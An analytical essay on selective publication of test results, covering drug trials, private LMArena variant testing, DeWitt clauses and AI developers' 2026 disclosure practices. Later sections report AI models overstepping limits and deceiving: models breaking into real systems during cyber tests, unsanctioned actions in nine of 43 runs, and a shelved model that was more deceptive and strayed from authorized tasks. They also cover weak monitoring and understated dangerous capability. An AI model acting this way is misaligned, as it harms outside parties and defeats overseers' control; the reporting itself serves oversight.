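In July 2001, GSK executives discussed whether to test the two drugs directly against each other. One saw no benefit, because "the best result would be equivalence." This written record is unusually direct evidence of a firm deciding against a test because it expected nothing good from the result. Genentech probably reasoned similarly about Lucentis and Avastin, but there is no comparable record of it.

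Another email that month concerned two other studies, in which Avandia had also done poorly. Asked whether GSK should publish them, an executive answered, "Not a chance," and added, "We have already published the better studies."

GSK argued that the senators had picked a handful of documents out of 14 million pages and taken them out of context. GSK (2010) said that Study 175 had collected no data on heart attacks and that the study's findings matched what was already published and printed on the Actos label. The company had given the FDA the data from the two other studies in 1999 and put them on its public register of trials. KFF Health News' *FDA Opens Two-Day Hearing To Examine Safety Of Diabetes Drug Avandia* quotes a company spokeswoman as saying GSK had not turned over Study 175 because it added no "significant new information."

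GSK was right that a small study of blood fats can't show that Avandia causes heart attacks. Its explanation for withholding the results is less convincing. If the results had merely confirmed the Actos label, publishing them would have done GSK little harm, and senior managers would have had no obvious reason to insist on secrecy. The FDA had the data from the two other studies, so the decision not to publish them mainly affected doctors.

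In the 2012 settlement, GSK also agreed to plead guilty to failing to report certain Avandia data to the FDA between 2001 and 2007, and to pay a $242.6 million fine for that offence. The Department of Justice did not name Study 175 in its announcement, but it alleged, in a civil claim that GSK settled, that the company had told doctors Avandia had a positive cholesterol profile without well-controlled studies to support this. Study 175 had given the company reason to doubt that message.

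Later research made the heart risk look less serious than the senators feared. According to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, the 2007 analysis found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on Avandia than on placebo or other diabetes drugs. A long trial called RECORD then found no increase compared with standard drugs, and independent experts who re-examined its data agreed. In November 2013 the FDA decided to remove most of its restrictions on the drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

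The evidence for the comparison of blood fats was stronger. MDedge's *Pioglitazone Beat Rosiglitazone In Lipid Level Improvement* describes a trial that compared the two drugs directly in 735 patients and found that Actos improved blood fats more. The trial did not show whether this prevented heart disease, but a doctor choosing between two similar drugs would have wanted to know the result.

### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

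An AI developer can publish the results of its best model version and withhold the rest, as a drug company does with trials. On LMArena, where users vote on models' answers, some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of the site's "battles" between models, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

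To find the private variants, the team recorded a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and used the models' answers about their identity to help work out who had made them. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten, the small company Reka one, and academic laboratories none. LMArena did not require developers to publish these variants' scores, and Singh and colleagues suspect it had told only some developers about the option.

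The team could not see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To estimate how much a developer can gain from such testing, they submitted their own models. First they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Next they tried two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B with slightly different strengths. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

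Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study because they thought LMArena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely, and they disclosed this in the paper. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their interpretation, but the two experiments are simple enough for another developer to repeat.

LMArena co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis." The organization said it was not unfair for some developers to submit more models than others, because any developer could submit more. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because the public couldn't try them. LMArena did agree to change how it chose which models to show. It had also promised to update its leaderboard policies earlier in April 2025, after Meta advertised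 the score of an experimental version of Llama 4.

### How much luck can add to the best of 27 scores

The 17-point gap between the identical copies came from chance, since a model's score depends on which users vote and what they ask. LMArena's margin of error for these scores was about 21 points either way. If this is the usual 95% margin, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 11 points.

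Now suppose that a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. The chance that none of the 27 does so is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one does. The average value of the best score, measured in standard errors above the truth, is

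∫ *x* · 27 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0

φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is smaller than *x*. The integral runs over all possible errors. The same formula gives the average gain for other numbers of variants.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score, in standard errors | In LMArena points, if one standard error is 11 |
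|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from one to ten adds 17 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about three.

These points have a fixed meaning. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

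where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' scores. A 22-point lead therefore means that users prefer the higher-scoring model in 53% of battles, ignoring ties. Few customers would notice such a small difference, but on a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places.

Publishing only the best result can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer's model is truly 15 points worse than a rival's. If each company tests one version, the worse model will score higher about one time in six. If the weaker company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score, while the rival tests one, the worse model will score higher about 70% of the time. Singh and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation.

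### When the variants differ in quality

Real variants are not equally good. Near the end of development, a company often has several candidates that it has trained in slightly different ways, and users will like some more than others. The best of 27 scores then reflects real differences as well as luck. Let σ_q be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and σ_e the standard error of measurement. If both are roughly normal, the best score will exceed the variants' average true score by about

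2.0 × √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

and the share of this gain that comes from luck is σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²). If the true scores vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 11 points each, the winner will score about 31 points above average. About half of that is a real advantage, which will persist when new users vote.

Singh and colleagues found larger gains in their simulations. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in one passage, but about 100 points from only ten variants in another. By the same calculation, a 50-point gain from 20 variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With a standard error of 11 points, luck would account for only about eight of the 50 points, and the rest would come from choosing a variant that users actually prefer.

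Picking the best candidate is an ordinary part of product development, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing. But using the same votes both to pick the winner and to report its score is misleading. Drug companies can avoid a similar problem by choosing a dose in a small early trial and then measuring its effect in a new one. A leaderboard could discard a model's private votes and score the released version on new ones. This would stop luck in the private tests from inflating the published score, while still letting developers test several candidates.

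New votes on LMArena would not show whether the winning variant is better at other tasks. Private testing gives a developer more questions from LMArena's users to train on. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also fine-tuned a model with different amounts of LMArena data. On ArenaHard, a test whose results closely match the site's rankings, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons without such data and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. The extra data helped little on other tasks. A developer could therefore select a variant that does perform better with LMArena's users but disappoints customers who bought it for other tasks.

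The same selection can make a model look weaker on a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer that measured its model's hacking ability 27 times and reported the lowest score would understate that ability by about two standard errors. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how many times the developer had run the test, because it could not tell from the size of the error or the accuracy of the reported score.

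### Keeping track of unreported runs

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for reporting AI test results. They reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, interviewed people who run or use such tests, and drew up a framework that covers a test from design to publication. The framework includes *preregistration* (a public, dated record of a study and its main measures, made before the results are known), pilot tests and logs of each run.

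The team also built an online tool that fills in the cards from public sources. It covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results, and it flags missing settings and conflicting results. In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a given model's result on a given benchmark. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Selective publication could contribute to these disagreements, but so could different prompts or software settings.

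An unreported run would not appear on the card. The tool collects published results, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out steps that usually leave no public trace, such as pilot runs and decisions made before a test. They feared that asking evaluators to enter these by hand would discourage them from using the cards. Such details belong in a separate preregistration that the card links to. A card for Llama 4 could show the advertised score and who had reported it, but readers would learn about the other 26 variants only if Meta had recorded them elsewhere. The cards are voluntary and have no compulsory fields, so a developer that wanted to hide its failed runs could leave the link out.

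A leaderboard runs the tests itself, so it doesn't have to rely on developers for this information. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. A smaller change would be to publish only the number of variants the developer tested beside each score. LMArena would not have to release scores for models the public can't use, and readers could estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

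## Contracts and access refusals that stop outside testing

A leaderboard's operators can report how many variants a developer tried only if they can test the developer's models. Since the 1980s, many software companies have restricted outside testing with a *DeWitt clause*, a license term that forbids publishing performance tests of a product without the vendor's consent.

### How the DeWitt clause arose

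In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. No standard test existed, so he wrote one with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. DeWitt explains in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that they filled tables of 1,000 and 10,000 rows with artificial data, which let them write queries that returned exactly 1% or 10% of the rows. The 32 queries covered basic operations such as finding, combining and changing records. The team ran them on DIRECT and on commercial products, and published the results with the products' names.

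Dan Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* reprints the 1983 benchmark results, in which Oracle did badly. One set of queries combined matching rows from two tables without an index, a lookup structure that saves the database from searching every row. Oracle took more than 100 times as long on these as the commercial version of Ingres, a rival product. Oracle and another commercial system, the IDM/500, both ran past the 300-unit limit on these queries, but Oracle was also slowest or close to it on most of the others. The researchers reported unfavorable results for their own machine, DIRECT, too. With indexes, it was slower than Oracle on two of the three queries of this kind.

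*DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) reports DeWitt's recollection that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, then called the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept him. DeWitt's own written history is milder, describing an unnamed chief executive who repeatedly complained to the department that the benchmark had treated his product unfairly. The account of the demand to fire DeWitt therefore rests on his memory about twenty years later.

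DeWitt told Dyck that "everybody" except IBM soon added a ban on publishing results to their licenses. But the benchmark had already exposed weaknesses, which vendors fixed, and the large differences between products gradually disappeared. DeWitt's group later built two benchmarks for databases with several simultaneous users. To avoid another fight, the researchers used them to test only one system. Vendors ignored the results, and DeWitt came to regret the group's caution.

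### What the clause forbids

Microsoft's license for its SQL Server database, which Moran (2003) quotes in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, barred customers from disclosing "the results of any benchmark test" to a third party without written approval. Customers could still run tests and use the results to choose a product, but they couldn't share them with other customers, so every buyer had to repeat the work. Researchers who wanted to publish often replaced the product's name with a label such as "DBMS-X."

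Some terms forbid testing as well as publishing the results. Luu quotes a Salesforce agreement that barred customers from accessing the service to monitor its performance or for any other benchmarking purpose.

A DeWitt clause lets a seller approve the publication of good outside test results and refuse bad ones, so the seller can still keep a bad score quiet. Buyers could take the clause as a sign that the product performs poorly. Luu mentions the argument that IBM's database is probably faster than Oracle's or Microsoft's, since only IBM lets people publish results. But when nearly every vendor has copied the clause, buyers can learn little from it about any one product.

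### Do careless benchmarks justify a ban?

Vendors say the clause protects customers from misleading results. A reader who worked for a vendor told Moran that testers often configure a database poorly, by accident or on purpose, and that requiring approval lets the vendor check the setup first. Moran added that a benchmark built around one application may be of little use for judging another.

The first concern is reasonable, and the 1983 results support it. Oracle took more than 300 units of time to run one query without an index and 7.94 with an index. A tester who forgot the index would have made Oracle look at least 37 times slower on that query than it could be.

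But a careful benchmark that shows a product to be slow violates a DeWitt clause just as a careless one does, and the vendor has no commercial reason to correct a mistake that makes its product look fast. Moran's second concern supports publishing many benchmarks more than publishing none. He concluded that removing the clauses would do more good than harm.

IBM was less restrictive. Its license, as Luu quotes it, let customers publish results if they disclosed their complete method, installed the latest updates and followed IBM's advice on tuning. Other people could then find and correct mistakes. Open testing still has drawbacks. DeWitt thought vendors had wasted some time on their "benchmark wars," and a later test became popular partly because it reduced each system to one number that suited marketing departments. Even so, DeWitt thought customers had clearly benefited.

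### The Network Associates case and reciprocal clauses

Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had a broader ban. It told customers they could not publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent. In 1999 the magazine *Network World* gave the company's Gauntlet firewall a poor review, and the company cited the ban when it demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2002, and in January 2003 a state judge ordered the company to stop using the wording.

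Network Associates had listed its ban on publishing benchmarks among "rules and regulations," and the judge found this deceptive because customers could have thought that the government had imposed the ban. She did not hold that every such ban is illegal, so a vendor that states its ban plainly in the license could argue that the case doesn't apply.

The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 later voided standard contract terms that stop customers from posting reviews, including performance assessments. It protects individuals who are parties to the contract, so a university or company that signs a database license may not be able to rely on it.

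Competition has weakened the clause too. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its ban on publishing benchmarks and added what Olsson and Xin, in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, call a "DeWitt Embrace Clause." A competitor that benchmarks Databricks agrees that Databricks may benchmark it in return, even if the competitor's own license forbids it. According to Olsson and Xin, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS have similar terms. Databricks had just set an official speed record, so it stood to benefit from published benchmarks.

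More recently, the database company PlanetScale replaced its ban with a reciprocal clause, which Dicken reprints in *Transparency in benchmarking*. Testers may publish results if they act in good faith and provide enough information for others to repeat the test, but this permission doesn't cover beta features. A similar exception in an AI developer's terms could matter a great deal, because developers often release new models as "previews."

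| Terms | May a customer run a test? | May the customer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft SQL Server, 2003** | Yes | Only with Microsoft's written approval |
| **Salesforce, as quoted by Luu** | No | No permitted test to publish |
| **IBM, as quoted by Luu** | Yes | Yes, with the full method, current updates and IBM's tuning advice |
| **Databricks, since 2021** | Yes | Yes, but a competitor must accept tests of its own product |
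| **PlanetScale** | Yes, in good faith | Yes, except for beta features, and the tester must accept tests of its own products |

Reciprocal clauses mainly help companies that compete with each other. An academic who tests Databricks gains no right to publish results about another vendor that still has a ban. Dicken writes that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative benchmarks.

### AI legal research tools

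A company that sells subscriptions can block a test without a contract clause by refusing to give the tester an account. Researchers at Stanford and Yale ran into this obstacle with AI tools for lawyers. These tools search a legal database and pass what they find to a language model, which writes an answer with links to cases and statutes. Vendors advertised this design as a remedy for hallucination, the false but plausible statements that language models often produce. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations," and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucination by relying on content from Westlaw, its legal database.

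Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which they released in May 2024 and published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They preregistered the study and wrote 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, 70 covered law that varied by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support the claim, so an answer that linked to a real case could still count as one.

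Thomson Reuters had turned down the researchers' requests for access to Westlaw's AI research tool, so they first tested a related product, Ask Practical Law AI. When the results came out, Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for such questions and gave the team access to the Westlaw tool. Westlaw's tool did worse, hallucinating on 33% of the questions, compared with 17% for both Ask Practical Law AI and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and completely, and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, or none, to more than 60%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%, so the legal tools improved on a general chatbot of that time.

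Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers really ask. The choice of questions could explain part of the gap, but the 22 questions with a false premise can't explain all of it. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 67 of the 202 questions. Even if those included all 22, it would still have hallucinated on about 45 of the other 180, or 25%. Outsiders couldn't check the 90% figure because the company had not published the test behind it.

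LexisNexis said it promised reliable linked citations, not perfect answers. That is a fair reading of the wording, but a lawyer could easily have taken "hallucination-free" to mean more.

The refusal kept a poor result for Westlaw's tool out of the study's first version. But Thomson Reuters provided access a few days later, which it had little reason to do if it knew how badly the tool would perform. It may have believed its own figure, or decided that continuing to refuse would look worse.

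### Who took part in the Vals comparisons

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, asked vendors to volunteer for a comparison on ordinary legal work. Its first report, in February 2025, covered products from Thomson Reuters, Harvey, vLex and Vecflow, with human lawyers as a baseline. Vendors chose which of seven tasks to enter. Harvey entered six and had the best AI score on five, including 94.8% on questions about documents. Lawyers did better than the AI tools at revising contracts and research in US financial filings.

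LexisNexis signed up for the comparison but withdrew, saying that a major upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the results out of date. This is plausible, since a test of the old version wouldn't have helped customers decide whether to use the new one. But AI products change so often that a vendor can nearly always give this reason. Whether LexisNexis submitted the upgraded product to the next comparison would be better evidence of its motive.

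In October 2025 Vals published a comparison on legal research, the task that the Stanford study had examined. It tested ChatGPT and products from three smaller legal companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which dominate legal research in the United States, were absent.

Buyers can't compare the Vals scores with the Stanford error rates because the questions and scoring differed. Both also describe older products. A law firm choosing a tool in December 2026 would learn little about the tool's current accuracy from a 2024 test, and nothing about Lexis or Westlaw from the October 2025 comparison. The firm could run its own trial, but most firms don't have time to write and grade 200 questions.

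### What AI developers' terms restrict

AI developers depend on published benchmarks to advertise their models, and the main terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not contain a general DeWitt clause. In 2025, Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, allowed customers to publish benchmark results if they included enough detail to repeat the test and let Google test their products in return. But anyone testing on behalf of another very large cloud company needed Google's consent.

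Other restrictions can still discourage testers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones, and the companies best equipped to run a difficult test are often competitors. Publishing a score doesn't build a competing model, but a competitor that also used the model's test answers to improve its own model might break the rule.

A dispute in 2025 showed that a developer can restrict a competitor's use of its model and still allow testing. *Wired* reported in August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools, and OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, and later that month the two companies published tests of each other's models.

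Developers can also suspend a tester's account. In January 2024 Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that Midjourney had banned Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted film characters. Later that year, when users tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model, the company warned them that they could lose access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, managed a Mozilla program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems.

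Midjourney faced a copyright problem, and OpenAI had openly given competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning, so neither case suggests that the company feared looking weak. But a researcher who depends on an account for a living may avoid any test that could lead to a ban, including tests of ordinary performance. Some researchers have proposed protecting people who test AI systems in good faith.

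Early-access programs can give the developer a veto over what testers publish, much like the one in a DeWitt clause. In November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. People outside the program had seen only videos OpenAI had approved. The artists protested by letting the public use the tool, and OpenAI suspended access within hours.

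### The September 2026 dispute over British access

Developers also choose whether AISI, the British institute that ran the Zero Energy test, gets a model before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving it to AISI first, though comparable American organizations did get access. No developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

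The company gave no reason for leaving AISI out. It announced that the model was available only to certain US organizations and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Mythos 5.1 was built for cybersecurity and life sciences. It had relaxed safeguards (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

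Politico gave a fuller explanation on September 24, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model." *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models released on September 22: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

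The official's account doesn't explain why AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. US officials may have finished with Astra first, or may not have applied the policy evenly. Outsiders couldn't check the rules. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that groups from the left and the right had asked for its release.

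Weak capability does not explain Anthropic's decision well. Jones describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most powerful model, and Anthropic let American organizations use it. A developer that feared a low score would gain little by withholding the model from only one of several capable testers.

Anthropic did have a possible reason to avoid a different sort of bad result, because in August AISI had reported worrying behavior by an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. But Anthropic published this assessment in October alongside a report by AISI, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to escape the institute's attention. Pressure from the US government explains more. The government had restricted exports of Mythos 5 in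 June and cut off foreign users, so Anthropic had good reason to want official approval before sending its successor abroad.

The delay still mattered because tests after release can find problems only once customers are already using the model. eWEEK's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers had previously received Anthropic's models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve the safeguards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

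The White House soon changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain.

The Zero Energy results came out on December 1. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI had versions of the models without cyber safeguards for those tests. Ordinary customers don't get those versions, so OpenAI must have cooperated on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model named in the September reports. AISI's earlier work on GPT-6 Astra may have relied on access granted before the White House request, but its work on GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence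 that the request did not end British testing of OpenAI's models.

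## How much AI developers disclose and what explains the gaps

AISI tests only a few leading models. For the rest, customers depend on whatever results the developer chooses to publish. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. For 31 of them, it found published safety results that it could match to the specific model. Only nine models had such results at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

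Counting every release gives a minor update as much weight as a flagship model, and these companies averaged 95 releases each. The results might look much better if only flagship models were counted. The companies may also have run tests without publishing them, as SemiAnalysis noted. Some testing is also done by outside organizations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a program in which a government-affiliated institute invites Chinese developers to register their models for assessment, then issues certificates and publicizes the results.

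### What Western developers publish

No similar count exists for American releases, but several audits cover parts of the record. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies, most of them American, that sell online access to their models. Seven published safety measurements, and six compared versions. None let outsiders confirm that customers were using the model the company had tested. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model it offers as "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

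Developers also run most of the published tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers had helped fund some of the outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside testers usually work under confidential contracts and that system cards often leave out details of their methods.

Developers disclose less about products built on models. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) had a system card for the agent itself. *Position* (2026) looked for public cards on 14 popular image and video generators and found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety.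 The researchers warn that a company may have safeguards it hasn't documented.

The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The average fell partly because the researchers made several questions harder and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

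Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

Most of the index's questions aren't about test results, so a low score on the index doesn't mean a company is hiding bad results. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published test results but rarely gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can raise a model's test score because the model may have already seen the answers.

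Public disclosure can also fall while governments learn more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this.

### How companies respond to outside findings

Developers often say nothing about problems that other people have already made public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 reports that governments, academics and testing organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

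For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific public response in proportion to the risk. A response counted only if the company announced a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and credited the finding for it. A company that fixed the fault quietly would count as not having responded. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

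Fear of revealing a weak model can't explain this silence, because the bad result was already public. A company might say nothing because an admission could help someone suing it, because it had fixed the problem and saw no benefit in drawing attention to it, or because it had done nothing about the problem.

### Disclosures that hurt the developer

Developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In October, Anthropic's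 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

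Developers look for misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, notes that OpenAI also disclosed a marked decline in how well this works for GPT-6 Astra, a model it did release.

These disclosures show unsafe behavior, but none shows a weak model. Breaking into a real company's systems takes considerable skill. The problems reported in GPT-6.1 Astra are closer to a product defect, since customers want an agent that sticks to its task, but a very capable model can still have them. The disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI will sometimes publish results that make them look careless or their models look dangerous, but they don't show whether either company would publish a result that made its model look mediocre.

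Admitting that a model is dangerous can even advertise its strength. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing." Moonshot came closer to admitting weakness when it said that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed DeepSeek on a hacking test, but it added that it had deliberately trimmed the model's training data.

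These disclosures were not entirely voluntary, because the victims of a break-in might have noticed it and gone public. What a company can disclose also depends on how hard it looks for incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training or test runs behind two cases it reported, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. OpenAI has since said that reviewing its agents' logs will take months. A company that monitored nothing would have no incidents to report, so a long list of incidents may reflect careful monitoring.

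### What each motive would leave unpublished

A developer might stay silent for at least six reasons, and each should leave a different pattern of gaps.

| Reason for silence | Where the gaps should be | What the developer should still publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak results** | Models that trail their rivals or their own marketing, and tests with easily compared scores | Tests on which the model does well |
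| **Cost** | Small companies, minor updates and expensive tests, such as trials with human volunteers | Cheap automated tests, whatever the score |
| **Release speed** | Documents due on launch day | The same results some weeks later |
| **Trade secrets** | Methods, training data and elicitation | Final scores |
| **Hazardous detail** | Biology and hacking, especially where the model scores high | Short summaries, with the full results going to governments |
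| **Legal exposure** | Incidents, and tests for harms that lead to lawsuits | Tests of ordinary skills |

Weak results alone don't easily explain the Chinese figures. If companies hid only their bad scores, those with strong models should have published theirs. In the worked example with voluntary disclosure, when few developers have tested, about half of those that have will publish. At that rate, a publication rate of 3.6% would mean that only about 7% of models had been tested. So either most of the 857 models had no safety test, or companies gained too little from a good safety score to bother publishing it. Cost or customers' lack of interest could explain either possibility.

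Comparisons between companies seem to fit the weak-results explanation better, but other differences between the companies could also explain them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C+ for risk assessment. Meta got D+ and xAI D−, while Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai failed. The three companies with the strongest models also got the best grades for sharing information. But they have more money and staff for testing, and regulators watch them more closely. The information-sharing grade also covers matters such as a company's positions on regulation, so it doesn't measure only openness about tests.

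The transparency index is evidence against the idea that developers with less capable models disclose less. IBM scored 95, although it isn't competing to have the most capable model. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to rank high.

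xAI scored only 14 and is a poor fit for the weak-results explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done none. xAI was promoting Grok 4 as one of the most capable models in the world, and it published a model card the following month. That sequence looks more like haste or indifference than fear of a low score.

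Release speed is the explanation with the most direct support, because many results do appear late. Of the 31 Chinese models with matched results, 22 had none available by launch day. Google provides a more specific example. Model Republic asked the company in early 2026, for the article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, whether it had published new risk tests for an updated version of Deep Think, its model for difficult reasoning problems. A spokesperson said that the existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had run additional tests. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google published the model card seven days after it began offering the model.

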